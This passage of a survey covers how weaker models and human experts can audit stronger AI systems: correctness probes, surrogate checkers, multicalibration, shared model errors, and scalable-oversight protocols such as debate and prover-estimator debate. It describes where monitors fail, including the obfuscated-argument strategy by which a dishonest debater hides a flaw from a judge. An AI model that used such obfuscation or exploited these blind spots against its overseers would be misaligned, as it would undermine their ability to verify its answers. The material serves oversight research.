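Activations carry information about correctness. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses the activations at an answer's first token to predict whether the answer is correct, and reports about 75% accuracy. But this result doesn't show that the auditor needs the activations of the model under audit.

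In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some used the model's own activations, and others used the activations of a different model of similar size on the same question. On full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked just as well. One reason is that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a sign that one would fail was also a sign that the other would.

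Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in maths. This may be because success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers, while any model can estimate a maths problem's difficulty from its text. Access to activations therefore seems to help a weak auditor modestly, mainly on factual questions.

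Activations can also mislead an auditor. Whether an answer is correct usually matches whether the model judges it correct when asked. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where the two differ. For example, a model might answer 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and then endorse its answer. Lu collected endorsed wrong answers and rejected correct answers from four models of up to 14 billion parameters. A simple probe trained only on correct and incorrect labels tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. This happened in all eight comparisons in which Lu trained the probe on one subject and tested it on another.

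Lu selected cases where the model was confident in its judgement, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are. But an overseer most needs to find confident mistakes, and on these a probe may reflect the model's own judgement.

### Small models as surrogates

Some methods need no training because the second model only reads the first model's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how improbable the answer is under a second model. If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to the tokens of a two-token answer, the score is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. Another score measures how uncertain the second model is at each token, regardless of which token the first model wrote there.

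On MMLU, the surprise score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The difference is largest for confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty can't reveal. In grade-school maths, the surprise score reached only 0.62. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two models' answers reached 0.90, but this takes more computation.

These experiments don't directly show what a weaker checker can do, because the second model was never less accurate than the first. On MMLU, a larger lead in accuracy did not make the second model a better checker, and models of the same size from different families worked well. But on trivia questions, a stronger second model did help. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, whose accuracy on these questions was almost the same, the surprise score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute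 such failures to knowledge gaps that the two models share.

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which act by sending instructions to other software, such as to issue a refund. An open model with 14 to 32 billion parameters reads the request, the available tools and the proposed action. It can then give a verdict, which is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked if the action is correct. Alternatively, it can measure how likely each value in the action is, such as the amount of a refund. Over five datasets, the small model's verdict beat the larger agent's stated confidence by only 0.022 in AUROC. The most striking result, 0.825 against 0.598 on hard coding problems, came from a large scorer rather than a small one.

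The verdict and the likelihood of the values fail in different cases. When an agent lacked a required value, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.517, barely above guessing. A 14-billion-parameter model's likelihoods worked as well as those of a model twice its size, but the larger model usually gave better verdicts. In some settings, likelier values were more often wrong, because the model favoured a common default over the unusual value that the request called for. An overseer therefore needs labelled examples to know whether a high likelihood indicates a correct value or an error. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to errors visible from the action and its context.

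A weaker model can help people evaluate a stronger one even if nobody trusts its predictions. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used small models to choose which cases people should label when estimating a large model's average loss. The small model forecasts the large model's loss on each case, and the procedure selects cases with high forecasts more often. It then gives those cases less weight, so the estimate stays correct on average however poor the forecasts are. When a 7-billion-parameter model guided the evaluation of a model ten times larger, the estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random selection.

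Shared errors are a problem even here. If both models are confidently wrong about a case, the forecast loss is low and the procedure rarely selects it. When it does, the case gets a large weight, which makes the estimate noisy. In Berrada and colleagues' experiments, the procedure clearly failed on one dataset, which had many incorrect labels. Such labels act like shared errors because both models confidently contradict them.

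### Multicalibrated reliability scores and judges

An auditor's findings can also improve a reliability score for the stronger model's answers. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, started with scores that estimate whether Qwen3-8B's answers are correct, and multicalibrated them for topics such as medicine. They then added groups based on the model's written reasoning. People wrote questions about the reasoning, such as whether it considered several plausible answers, and another language model answered them for each case.

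Among computer security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, the topic-based scores looked accurate, since confidence averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with grouping by topic alone. The reasoning serves the same purpose here as activations do for a weak auditor, but people can read it. It doesn't have to describe the model's computation faithfully, as long as it correlates with the errors.

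*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) multicalibrates language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges often favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or one from their own model family, and each bias makes them miscalibrated on a group of comparisons. The method corrects the judge's confidence using a representation of the text, such as the numerical summary from an embedding model.

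Its main theorem shows when this protects a group that nobody has named. The group's remaining bias depends partly on how much of the judge's error the representation misses, multiplied by how much of the group's membership it misses. The bias can therefore be small if the representation captures either one well and the correction can use what it captures. If it captures neither, the bias can remain even with perfect calibration, as the errors did in the program that gave every patient 0.5. Naming the group and adding it to the representation removes this part of the bias, so it is worth publishing a list of groups even when an automatic search is available. On five benchmarks, the method reduced bias for both named and unnamed groups and improved the judge's predictions.

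### When models share errors

The main objection to all these auditors is that language models make many of the same mistakes, so a weaker model may miss the stronger one's errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this objection in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measure how much more often two models agree than would be expected from their accuracies. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement above that level counts as similarity. The measure also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

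Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges still favored similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

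Later studies also found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of automatic judge and found that language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of these shared errors may reflect doubtful labels, given disagreement among the human raters.

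The evidence on weaker checkers is more encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers with known preferences. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. But the correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

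Even with a low correlation, the small judges would raise many false alarms as auditors. The frontier judges were right 89% of the time on average and the small ones 66%. With a correlation of 0.07, a small judge would be right on about 57% of a frontier judge's errors, but only about 18% of its disagreements would point to a real error. By the same calculation, one of the three closely correlated frontier judges would catch only about 40% of another's errors, but half of its disagreements would be right. A weak checker can therefore narrow down where to look, if someone else has time to examine many false alarms.

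Goel and colleagues also found that weaker models contain knowledge that stronger ones lack. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the answers of models with 1 to 3 billion, and the stronger models improved more when their mistakes differed from the weaker models' mistakes. The weak model got some test cases right that a strong model got wrong even after training on the correct answers. When the strong model was trained on the weak model's answers instead, it got 42% of these cases right.

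The objection holds for an auditor that relies on its own judgment of an answer, because it can't flag a mistake that it would make itself. An auditor trained on graded answers can flag such mistakes, because it can learn that both models fail on a certain kind of question even if it can't answer those questions itself. Xiao and colleagues found that their small model learned partly which questions are difficult for language models in general, and that this knowledge carried over from one model to another. But this training requires someone who can grade the stronger model's answers. Shared errors do the most damage when nobody can, because the auditor then has only its own judgment to rely on.

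## Checkers who know things the model does not

A doctor who has met the patient may find errors that nobody could find by reading the file. The earlier program gives everyone a 0.6 chance of survival, although 80% of group one and 40% of group two survive. Suppose group two consists of patients who look frail in person, and nothing in the file is related to frailty. A test that reads only the file and the outcome then has an advantage of zero, however many gates it has. The doctor, who saw how frail each patient looked, has a test with an advantage of 0.2.

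Her observation is side information, a fact that the checker has and the predictor's input lacks. Dwork and colleagues point out that a description can identify every individual and still lack the facts that matter. A person's genome, for example, almost always identifies them but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. A human checker may easily add the missing fact, and a predictor that passed every efficient test on the old description may then fail.

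### Adding facts to the file

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose auditing again on the richer description. The developer collects new data that include the added fact, enlarges the class of tests so that they can use it, and then continues the search for failed tests from the existing predictor. In the example, adding frailty to the file reveals the advantage of 0.2, and the correction proceeds as it did when the file recorded the group.

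The number of useful additions is limited for the same reason as the number of corrections. Nature's probabilities don't depend on what the file records, so adding a fact never increases the predictor's squared distance from them. A single limit on corrections therefore covers the predictor's whole history. If it started by predicting 0.5 for everyone and ε is 0.1, the limit is 25. Each added fact that raises some test's advantage above ε requires at least one correction, so at most 25 additions can do this.

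The bound does not show which facts are still missing. It also does not account for facts that matter greatly to only a few people, because errors in small groups give tests little advantage. Each added fact also requires new outcome data before it can be used. A hospital that starts recording frailty today must wait five years for its first five-year survival results, unless old notes mention frailty.

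### Cases that look the same to every model

Someone has to name the missing fact before a developer can add it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, remove this requirement by reversing the roles. They look for sets of cases that no model in a class can tell apart, then check whether an expert can. The expert has to forecast each case but need not explain the forecasts.

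Let ℱ be the class of models that someone could feasibly use, X the recorded description of a case, and Y its outcome. A set S of cases is α-indistinguishable if every model f in ℱ obeys

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so within S no model's forecasts track the outcomes closely. A multicalibrated partition divides all the cases into such sets. Outcome rates can differ greatly between sets, but once we know which set a case is in, the models' forecasts add little information about its outcome.

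Within each set, Alur and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's forecast Ŷ. They prove that, for every model f in ℱ,

squared error of the line + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ squared error of f + 2α

where all the quantities refer to cases in that set. Suppose half the patients in a set are ill, and a doctor calls half of them ill and is right 70% of the time. She correctly calls 35% of all the patients ill, against the 25% expected from guessing, so the covariance is 0.10 and the second term is 0.04. The line predicts 0.7 for the patients she calls ill and 0.3 for the rest, which gives a squared error of 0.21. If α is 0.005, no model in the class can have a squared error below 0.21 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.24.

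The proof compares both sides with a forecast of the set's average outcome for everyone in it. A model can improve on that forecast only through its covariance with the outcome, so it gains at most 2α. The line gains Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. Since Ŷ is between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the line gains at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

The expert's forecasts can help even if they are no more accurate than the models'. If she is reliably wrong, the line slopes downwards and her forecasts are still useful. If her forecasts are unrelated to the outcome, the line is flat and the method ignores them. A version of the theorem also covers written notes, if an algorithm first turns them into a reasonably calibrated forecast.

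### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Alur and colleagues applied the method to eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. Eight radiologists had read the 500 X-rays in the test set. The majority verdict of five of them served as the correct answer, and the other three acted as the experts.

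Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the models. But all eight models classified 148 of the X-rays (29.6%) as showing a collapse, so their answers could not separate the patients in this group who had one from those who did not. The reported rates imply that 42 of the 148 had no collapse. The three radiologists correctly identified 18, 20 and 8 of these 42, but missed 17, 29 and 7 of the 106 real cases.

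This signal is real but modest. Always reporting a collapse is right for 106 of the 148 patients, and the three radiologists were right for 107, 97 and 107, so handing these patients to a radiologist would gain almost nothing in accuracy. The benefit comes from combining the radiologist's verdict with the model's prediction. When the first radiologist cleared one of these patients, the chance of a collapse fell from 72% to 49%. By the theorem, using her verdicts lowers the squared error in this set by at least 0.012 from the best constant forecast's 0.203.

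The class is also very small, with only eight yes-or-no verdicts. Most such models compute a score before giving a verdict, and a class that included the scores might separate some of these patients. The correct answers came from other radiologists, so part of the signal may be reading habits that radiologists share. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions, and the remaining two had too little data to tell.

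In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The class was much larger, containing every regression tree of depth five or less on 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people. A predictor boosted from such trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But people's guesses still correlated with success within each of the three ranges its predictions fell into.

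### Doctors in the emergency room

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine recorded facts, such as pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The study treated each decision to admit as a forecast that the patient would need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home.

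Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had a serious outcome. Their decisions were right 55% of the time and caught 99% of the serious cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98%. On average, then, the doctors added nothing obvious to a simple score. The study went on to compare their decisions with the outcomes among patients who looked alike in one of three senses:

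| Patients who share | Number of sets | What a doctor's signal implies |
|---|---|---|
| All nine recorded facts | 669 | She knows something beyond those facts |
| The same score | Up to 24 | The score omits something useful |
| A set that trees of depth three can't divide further | 7 | She has a fact or a rule that such trees lack |

When the patients were divided into 669 sets, most sets contained only a handful of patients, and the data could not show which patients benefited from a doctor's judgement. At most values of the score, the doctors' decisions clearly still predicted outcomes. The seven sets are a compromise between these extremes. The researchers built them from 2,893 patients. Among the remaining 724, the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes inside the sets, but adding the decisions to the forecast lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference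 that could be due to chance.

The sets can also guide which decisions to automate. One policy leaves the decisions in a single set to the doctors and automates the other 86%. It admits 53.6% of the patients who turn out not to need admission, compared with the doctors' 77.0%, but it catches only 97.4% of serious cases, below the minimum of 99% that clinical guidelines require.

### Missing facts and missing rules

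An expert may outperform a class of models because she knows a fact that isn't in the record, applies a rule that isn't in the class, or both. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, as the models did, so their signal can't have come from side information.

The sex-and-age example, in which only the combination of the two facts predicts survival, shows how changing the class ℱ can separate the explanations. If ℱ contains only weighted sums of sex and age group, the whole population is one indistinguishable set. A doctor who has noticed the pattern can still forecast every outcome correctly, with a covariance of 0.25, using only facts in the file. Once ℱ includes trees with two levels of splits, the partition has to separate the survivors from the others, and her forecasts add nothing within either set. Enlarging ℱ does not remove the advantage of a doctor who sees frailty, because the new models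 still use the same file.

The limiting case is a comparison of patients with identical records, whom no function of the record can separate. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes that comparison without needing large groups. It pairs bleeding patients whose nine facts are the same or nearly the same, and tests over all the pairs whether doctors distinguish them better than chance. The evidence that they do was strong (p = 1/1001). However, the facts are coarse, because the score sorts measurements such as haemoglobin into bands. A doctor who reads the exact value knows more than the score's inputs contain, but a developer could remove that advantage by giving the model the exact value. Likewise, people in the escape-room experiment saw whole photographs while the models received 33 features, but a model that accepts images could be given the same photographs.

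Another option, suggested in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, is to let ℱ contain every function that a circuit of limited size can compute. If the size limit is high enough to cover any rule the expert could apply, any remaining signal must come from information outside the record. For models that answer yes or no, Alur and colleagues prove that if some model in the class accounts for all of the expert's signal in each set, her covariance with the outcome is at most √(α/2). With α = 0.005 this bound is 0.05, so no model in the class accounts for all of the signal from the doctor whose covariance is 0.10. But learning a partition for such a rich class can be very hard, and the triage study was limited to trees of depth three.

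Neither the covariance nor the p-value identifies the missing fact, but a checker's records can offer clues. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studies 520 students at Georgia State University whose advisers received algorithmic alerts, logged what they did at 5,269 meetings and wrote 1,888 comments. For five kinds of intervention, the advisers' choices were related to students' later results even after the analysis accounted for the data available to an algorithm. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two in three interventions plausibly used information that an algorithm lacked. The comments mention personal circumstances, money problems and career goals, which the university could start to record.

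This evidence is weaker than the medical evidence because advice can change the outcome. If advisers had chosen students at random and the advice had worked, their choices would still have been related to later results. Schechtman and colleagues therefore describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, and they prove that observational data alone can't establish expert targeting.

Side information can also help weaker models. A loss predictor can gain from the external representations that Gollakota and colleagues describe, just as the hospital gains from a record of frailty.

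### The doctor's confidence as a group

So far the expert's judgement has gone into the model's forecast, but in most hospitals the doctor sees the forecast and then makes the decision herself. One doctor may ignore it for patients with high blood pressure, and another may ignore it for patients over 65. Alur and colleagues prove that a partition multicalibrated for all such habits, as well as for the models, gives forecasts that are nearly the best available for every doctor on the patients for whom she follows them. The theorem covers only habits that depend on recorded facts, so it does not apply to a doctor who overrides the forecast because a patient looks frail.

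In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) represent what a doctor knows by a single number, her confidence before she sees the model's. They assume that a rational doctor never becomes less willing to treat when her confidence or the model's goes up. Under this assumption, they prove that a perfectly calibrated model can make it impossible for her to make the best decisions.

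For example, suppose a model predicts a 0.4 or 0.6 chance that treatment will help, the doctor is either doubtful or confident, and all four combinations are equally common. The treatment actually helps in these proportions of cases:

| | Model predicts 0.4 | Model predicts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 60% | 30% |
| Doctor is confident | 20% | 90% |

The model is calibrated, since the columns average 40% and 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the rows average 45% and 55%. The best policy is to treat in the top left and bottom right cells, which is right 75% of the time. But a doctor who treats when both numbers are low also has to treat when either is higher, so she cannot follow this policy. Her best option is to treat only in the bottom right cell, which is right 70% of the time.

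Multicalibrating the model on groups defined by the doctor's confidence solves this. The model then shows 0.6 or 0.3 when she is doubtful and 0.2 or 0.9 when she is confident, so she can treat whenever it shows more than 0.5. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the property this relies on alignment, which requires that the outcome not become less likely when neither her confidence nor the model's falls. If violations are at most α, with a small share of cases exempt, some rational policy is at most 2.5α less accurate than the best one.

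This also enriches the description, because the doctor's confidence can reflect whatever she noticed about the patient, even if she couldn't put it into words. The correction is simple because the groups are few and don't overlap. But she has to report her confidence before she sees the system's, and two doctors who noticed quite different things may report the same number.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the theory on 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made with AI advice. The four tasks were to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognise cities and guess incomes. Alignment was best for cities, the only task in which people with advice outperformed the AI alone. It was worst for incomes, where one violation reached 0.298. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the paper calls for an experiment that varies alignment within one task.

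### Changing alignment in a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran that experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red. They then saw an AI's probability that the card would be red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated, and the 21 cards were the participants' side information.

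Three groups of about 100 people had the same AI but saw differently selected cards. In the least aligned group, the cards tended to be skewed in the same direction as the AI's error, so if the AI's probability of red was too low, participants tended to see too few red cards as well. The largest alignment violation was 0.20 in this group, 0.10 in a group whose cards were skewed in the opposite direction, and 0.06 in a group that saw a fair sample. When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the least aligned group.

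But the different cards changed what people knew as well as how well the AI suited them. A cleaner comparison is between the least aligned group and a fourth group, whose cards were selected the same way but whose AI was multicalibrated on data from 302 other people. In the fourth group, the largest violation fell to 0.12, and people ended on the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when people's first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. The highest accuracy a rational player could reach also hardly differed between the groups, so the limit in the 2023 theorem explains little of the 15 points.

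Alignment may also reduce how much experience people need. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares what a decision maker has to learn with and without it. With four levels of her own confidence and ten of the AI's, there are 40 combinations to learn about separately. Under perfect alignment, she needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence. The study replayed data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs made fewer poor decisions than one that treated every combination separately, except in the income task. These learners were algorithms, and they saw the outcome after every decision, whereas a doctor may never find out what would have happened to a patient she didn't treat.

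Groups based on confidence can also shift once people start to use the AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI displays. If this carries over to later cases, a doctor's confidence will reveal less of what she alone noticed, and the developer will need fresh data to correct the model. People's confidence may also become more accurate with practice, and according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), they do not necessarily learn most from the best-calibrated display.

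## Checkers as judges inside a protocol

A person can help check an AI system without running the difficult tests herself. A second AI system searches for small questions, such as whether one step of an argument is right, and she answers them. The class of tests then describes the second system, with the person only as a source of answers, so it doesn't have to describe what people can compute or notice.

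### Debate before a bounded judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in a zero-sum game in front of a human judge. Both agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and only experiments can establish whether it is.

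To study what the game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, this judge can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time. With one agent proposing solutions, it can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two agents that play perfectly over polynomially many turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

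For example, suppose an agent claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It has to say how many are in each half of the range, and if the two counts add up to 26, at least one must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the agent splits it again, and after about seven splits they are arguing about a single number, such as 91. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 91 is prime. A range of a trillion numbers would take about 40 splits.

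*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) added human judgement to the theory. Its judge is also an algorithm, but it can send questions to an oracle, a black box that represents a person's judgement. The debaters use the oracle too, which in practice means predicting what people would say, so only the judge's questions take up human time. In the paper's example, an AI system drafts a contract that is too long for experts to read in full for every round of training. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that, under suitable assumptions, the judge needs only a fixed number of human answers, however long the contract is. An honest debater can win in polynomial time even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. One version of the theorem allows a person's answers to the same question to vary at random.

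However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. Recursive debate avoids this by breaking a claim into subclaims and expanding only the disputed one, as in the primes example.

### Flaws that nobody can find

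Recursive debate has a serious weakness, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument problem. When they tested debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate (*Debate update*, 2020).

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that the number has prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. The same happens at every further split, so the debate almost always ends at a true statement. In the debate about primes below 100, the opponent could find the error by counting.

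The judge can't side against every argument that might hide a flaw, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then claim that there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge might learn to recognise the factoring trick, but they found nothing similar to recognise in the physics debates. They also found that the honest side often needed the judge to be at least 99% confident about a small question, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

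### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's task. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then has to find an error in those probabilities.

Suppose a claim is true only if four subclaims are all true, and a person can judge each subclaim directly. The debate then has four steps:

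1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The protocol draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and the prover earns 1/16 if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists the four subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each of the 16 combinations of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether the claim would be true (1) or false (0). It subtracts the estimator's earlier probability from this number and divides by four. The prover gains the result if it said "too low" and loses it if it said "too high".
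4. The prover picks one subclaim and bets on whether the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high. A person judges the subclaim, and the prover gains or loses the full difference.

If the subclaims were too complicated for a person to judge, the prover would split the chosen one again, and the middle steps would repeat before anyone judged a subclaim. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

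In the factoring example, suppose the four subclaims say there is no factor in each of four ranges below the number's square root. Exactly one range contains a factor, and as far as anyone can tell, each is equally likely to be the one. The estimator correctly gives the claim probability 0, and gives probability 1/4 to each combination with exactly one false subclaim. The claim is false in all of these combinations, so the prover gains nothing in step 3. Each subclaim therefore has probability 0.75. If the prover bets that this is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, which averages to zero. If the prover had said that the number has factors, it would have earned 1/16.

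The estimator needs probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims because the subclaims are linked. If it treated the four as independent, each with probability 0.75, it would assign a probability of 0.32 to all four being true. The prover could then exploit the mismatch between that figure and the estimator's earlier answer of 0.

Now suppose that the claim and all four subclaims are true. If the estimator is honest, the prover earns 1/16. An estimator that gives the claim probability 0 avoids this payment but later loses 1/4, which is more than it saved. If it then rates all the subclaims as true, it contradicts its first answer and loses the 1/4 in step 3. If it instead gives each subclaim 0.75 again, it loses the 1/4 when a person confirms the subclaim that the prover attacks.

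### The prover as distinguisher

The general theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels of splitting, and let ρ be the stability parameter, which also sets how fast the stakes grow. In the example, d is 1 and ρ is 4.

Completeness concerns an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is stable. If these conditions hold for nearly all questions, then on nearly all of them the prover earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. Soundness says that for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

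(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a tolerance. In the example, a prover that is right 70% of the time earns at most 0.7/16 + η, while an honest prover with a stable argument earns 1/16. Training that maximises the prover's reward against an estimator that responds well to it should therefore lead to correct answers.

The proof of soundness uses outcome indistinguishability. A case is a set of subclaims from a debate, the outcome is which of them are true, and the estimator is the predictor. The tests are small circuits that can query the prover and have access to the estimator's probabilities. Every bet the prover might place corresponds to a test, so if no test has a large advantage, no bet can earn much. The class of tests has to cover what the AI prover can detect. The human is not a distinguisher, so nobody has to work out which tests a person might run.

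The estimator is built like the correction procedure for circuits, starting from equal probabilities for all combinations. With q subclaims per split and n bits per question, it has at most about q × 2³q × n × d²/η² gates. Each gate may call the prover, so a more capable prover leads to a more capable estimator.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' description of this computation as comparable to the prover's holds only when q, the number of subclaims, is small. The factor 2^(3q) is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten. No one can run the construction, because every correction needs the true answers. The theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but training has to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over questions, so the answer to any particular question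 may be wrong.

### Stable and unstable arguments

A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. When ρ is small, small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. If a conclusion requires nine subclaims to be true, and they are, ρ is 9, because one answer could always be wrong even though each is wrong with probability only 1/9. But if the conclusion is that most of nine studies support a drug, and six do, ρ is only 3, because at least two of the answers about those six would have to be wrong to overturn it.

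With three levels of splitting, training needs on the order of ρ³ debates before it produces a useful signal. This is 27 debates for the majority claims and 729 for the claims that need every subclaim, which equals the total number of subclaims at the bottom level. However, with nine subclaims per split, the factor 2^(3q) is already about 134 million, so this stability requires a very large estimator.

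An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim on its own. The difference matters in the factoring example, where each subclaim is false with probability 0.25, but if three are true, the fourth is certainly false. An estimator could use this pattern to cast doubt on a true claim, but a limit on errors in conditional probabilities would exclude it. The prover can attack only one subclaim at a time, so the human's answer penalizes only the error in that subclaim's marginal probability.

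Some true claims have no stable argument that the prover can find. For example, every step in a long mathematical proof may be essential. If the protocol runs with a small ρ, it rejects such claims even when both AI systems correctly classify them as true, because it can't distinguish them from false claims with a hidden flaw. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so these rejections make the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. Computer-checked proofs would help with mathematics, but legal arguments can also depend on every step and usually have no formal proof.

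The protocol in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) similarly doesn't cover results that a single human answer could change. Unlike debate, it doesn't assume that one of the debaters argues for the truth. Its verifier questions a single AI system and can restore it to a saved state between questions, so the system can't adapt an answer to questions it received after that state. If changing a share ε of all the human answers in the computation would leave the result the same, the verifier needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of human judgement, it needed a median of about 76 answers to check computations that used up to 67 million.

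### Agreement through conversation

In debate, the human only judges, but a doctor may also know facts about a patient that the model lacks. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a model and a person exchange probabilities until they differ by at most ε. Both must satisfy conversation calibration. For the doctor, this means that among the cases where she says 0.8 just after the model has said 0.6, the outcome occurs 80% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of numbers and every round. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) describes the same condition as calibration that still holds after conditioning on the other party's previous forecast. This is multicalibration with groups defined by the other party's last message, so the doctor's messages determine some of the tests the model must pass.

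In the earlier example, a program gives every patient a 0.6 chance of survival, and a doctor can see which patients are frail. She replies to the program's prediction with 0.4 for frail patients and 0.8 for the others. The program then outputs her number, and they agree. Both are calibrated throughout, and the average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

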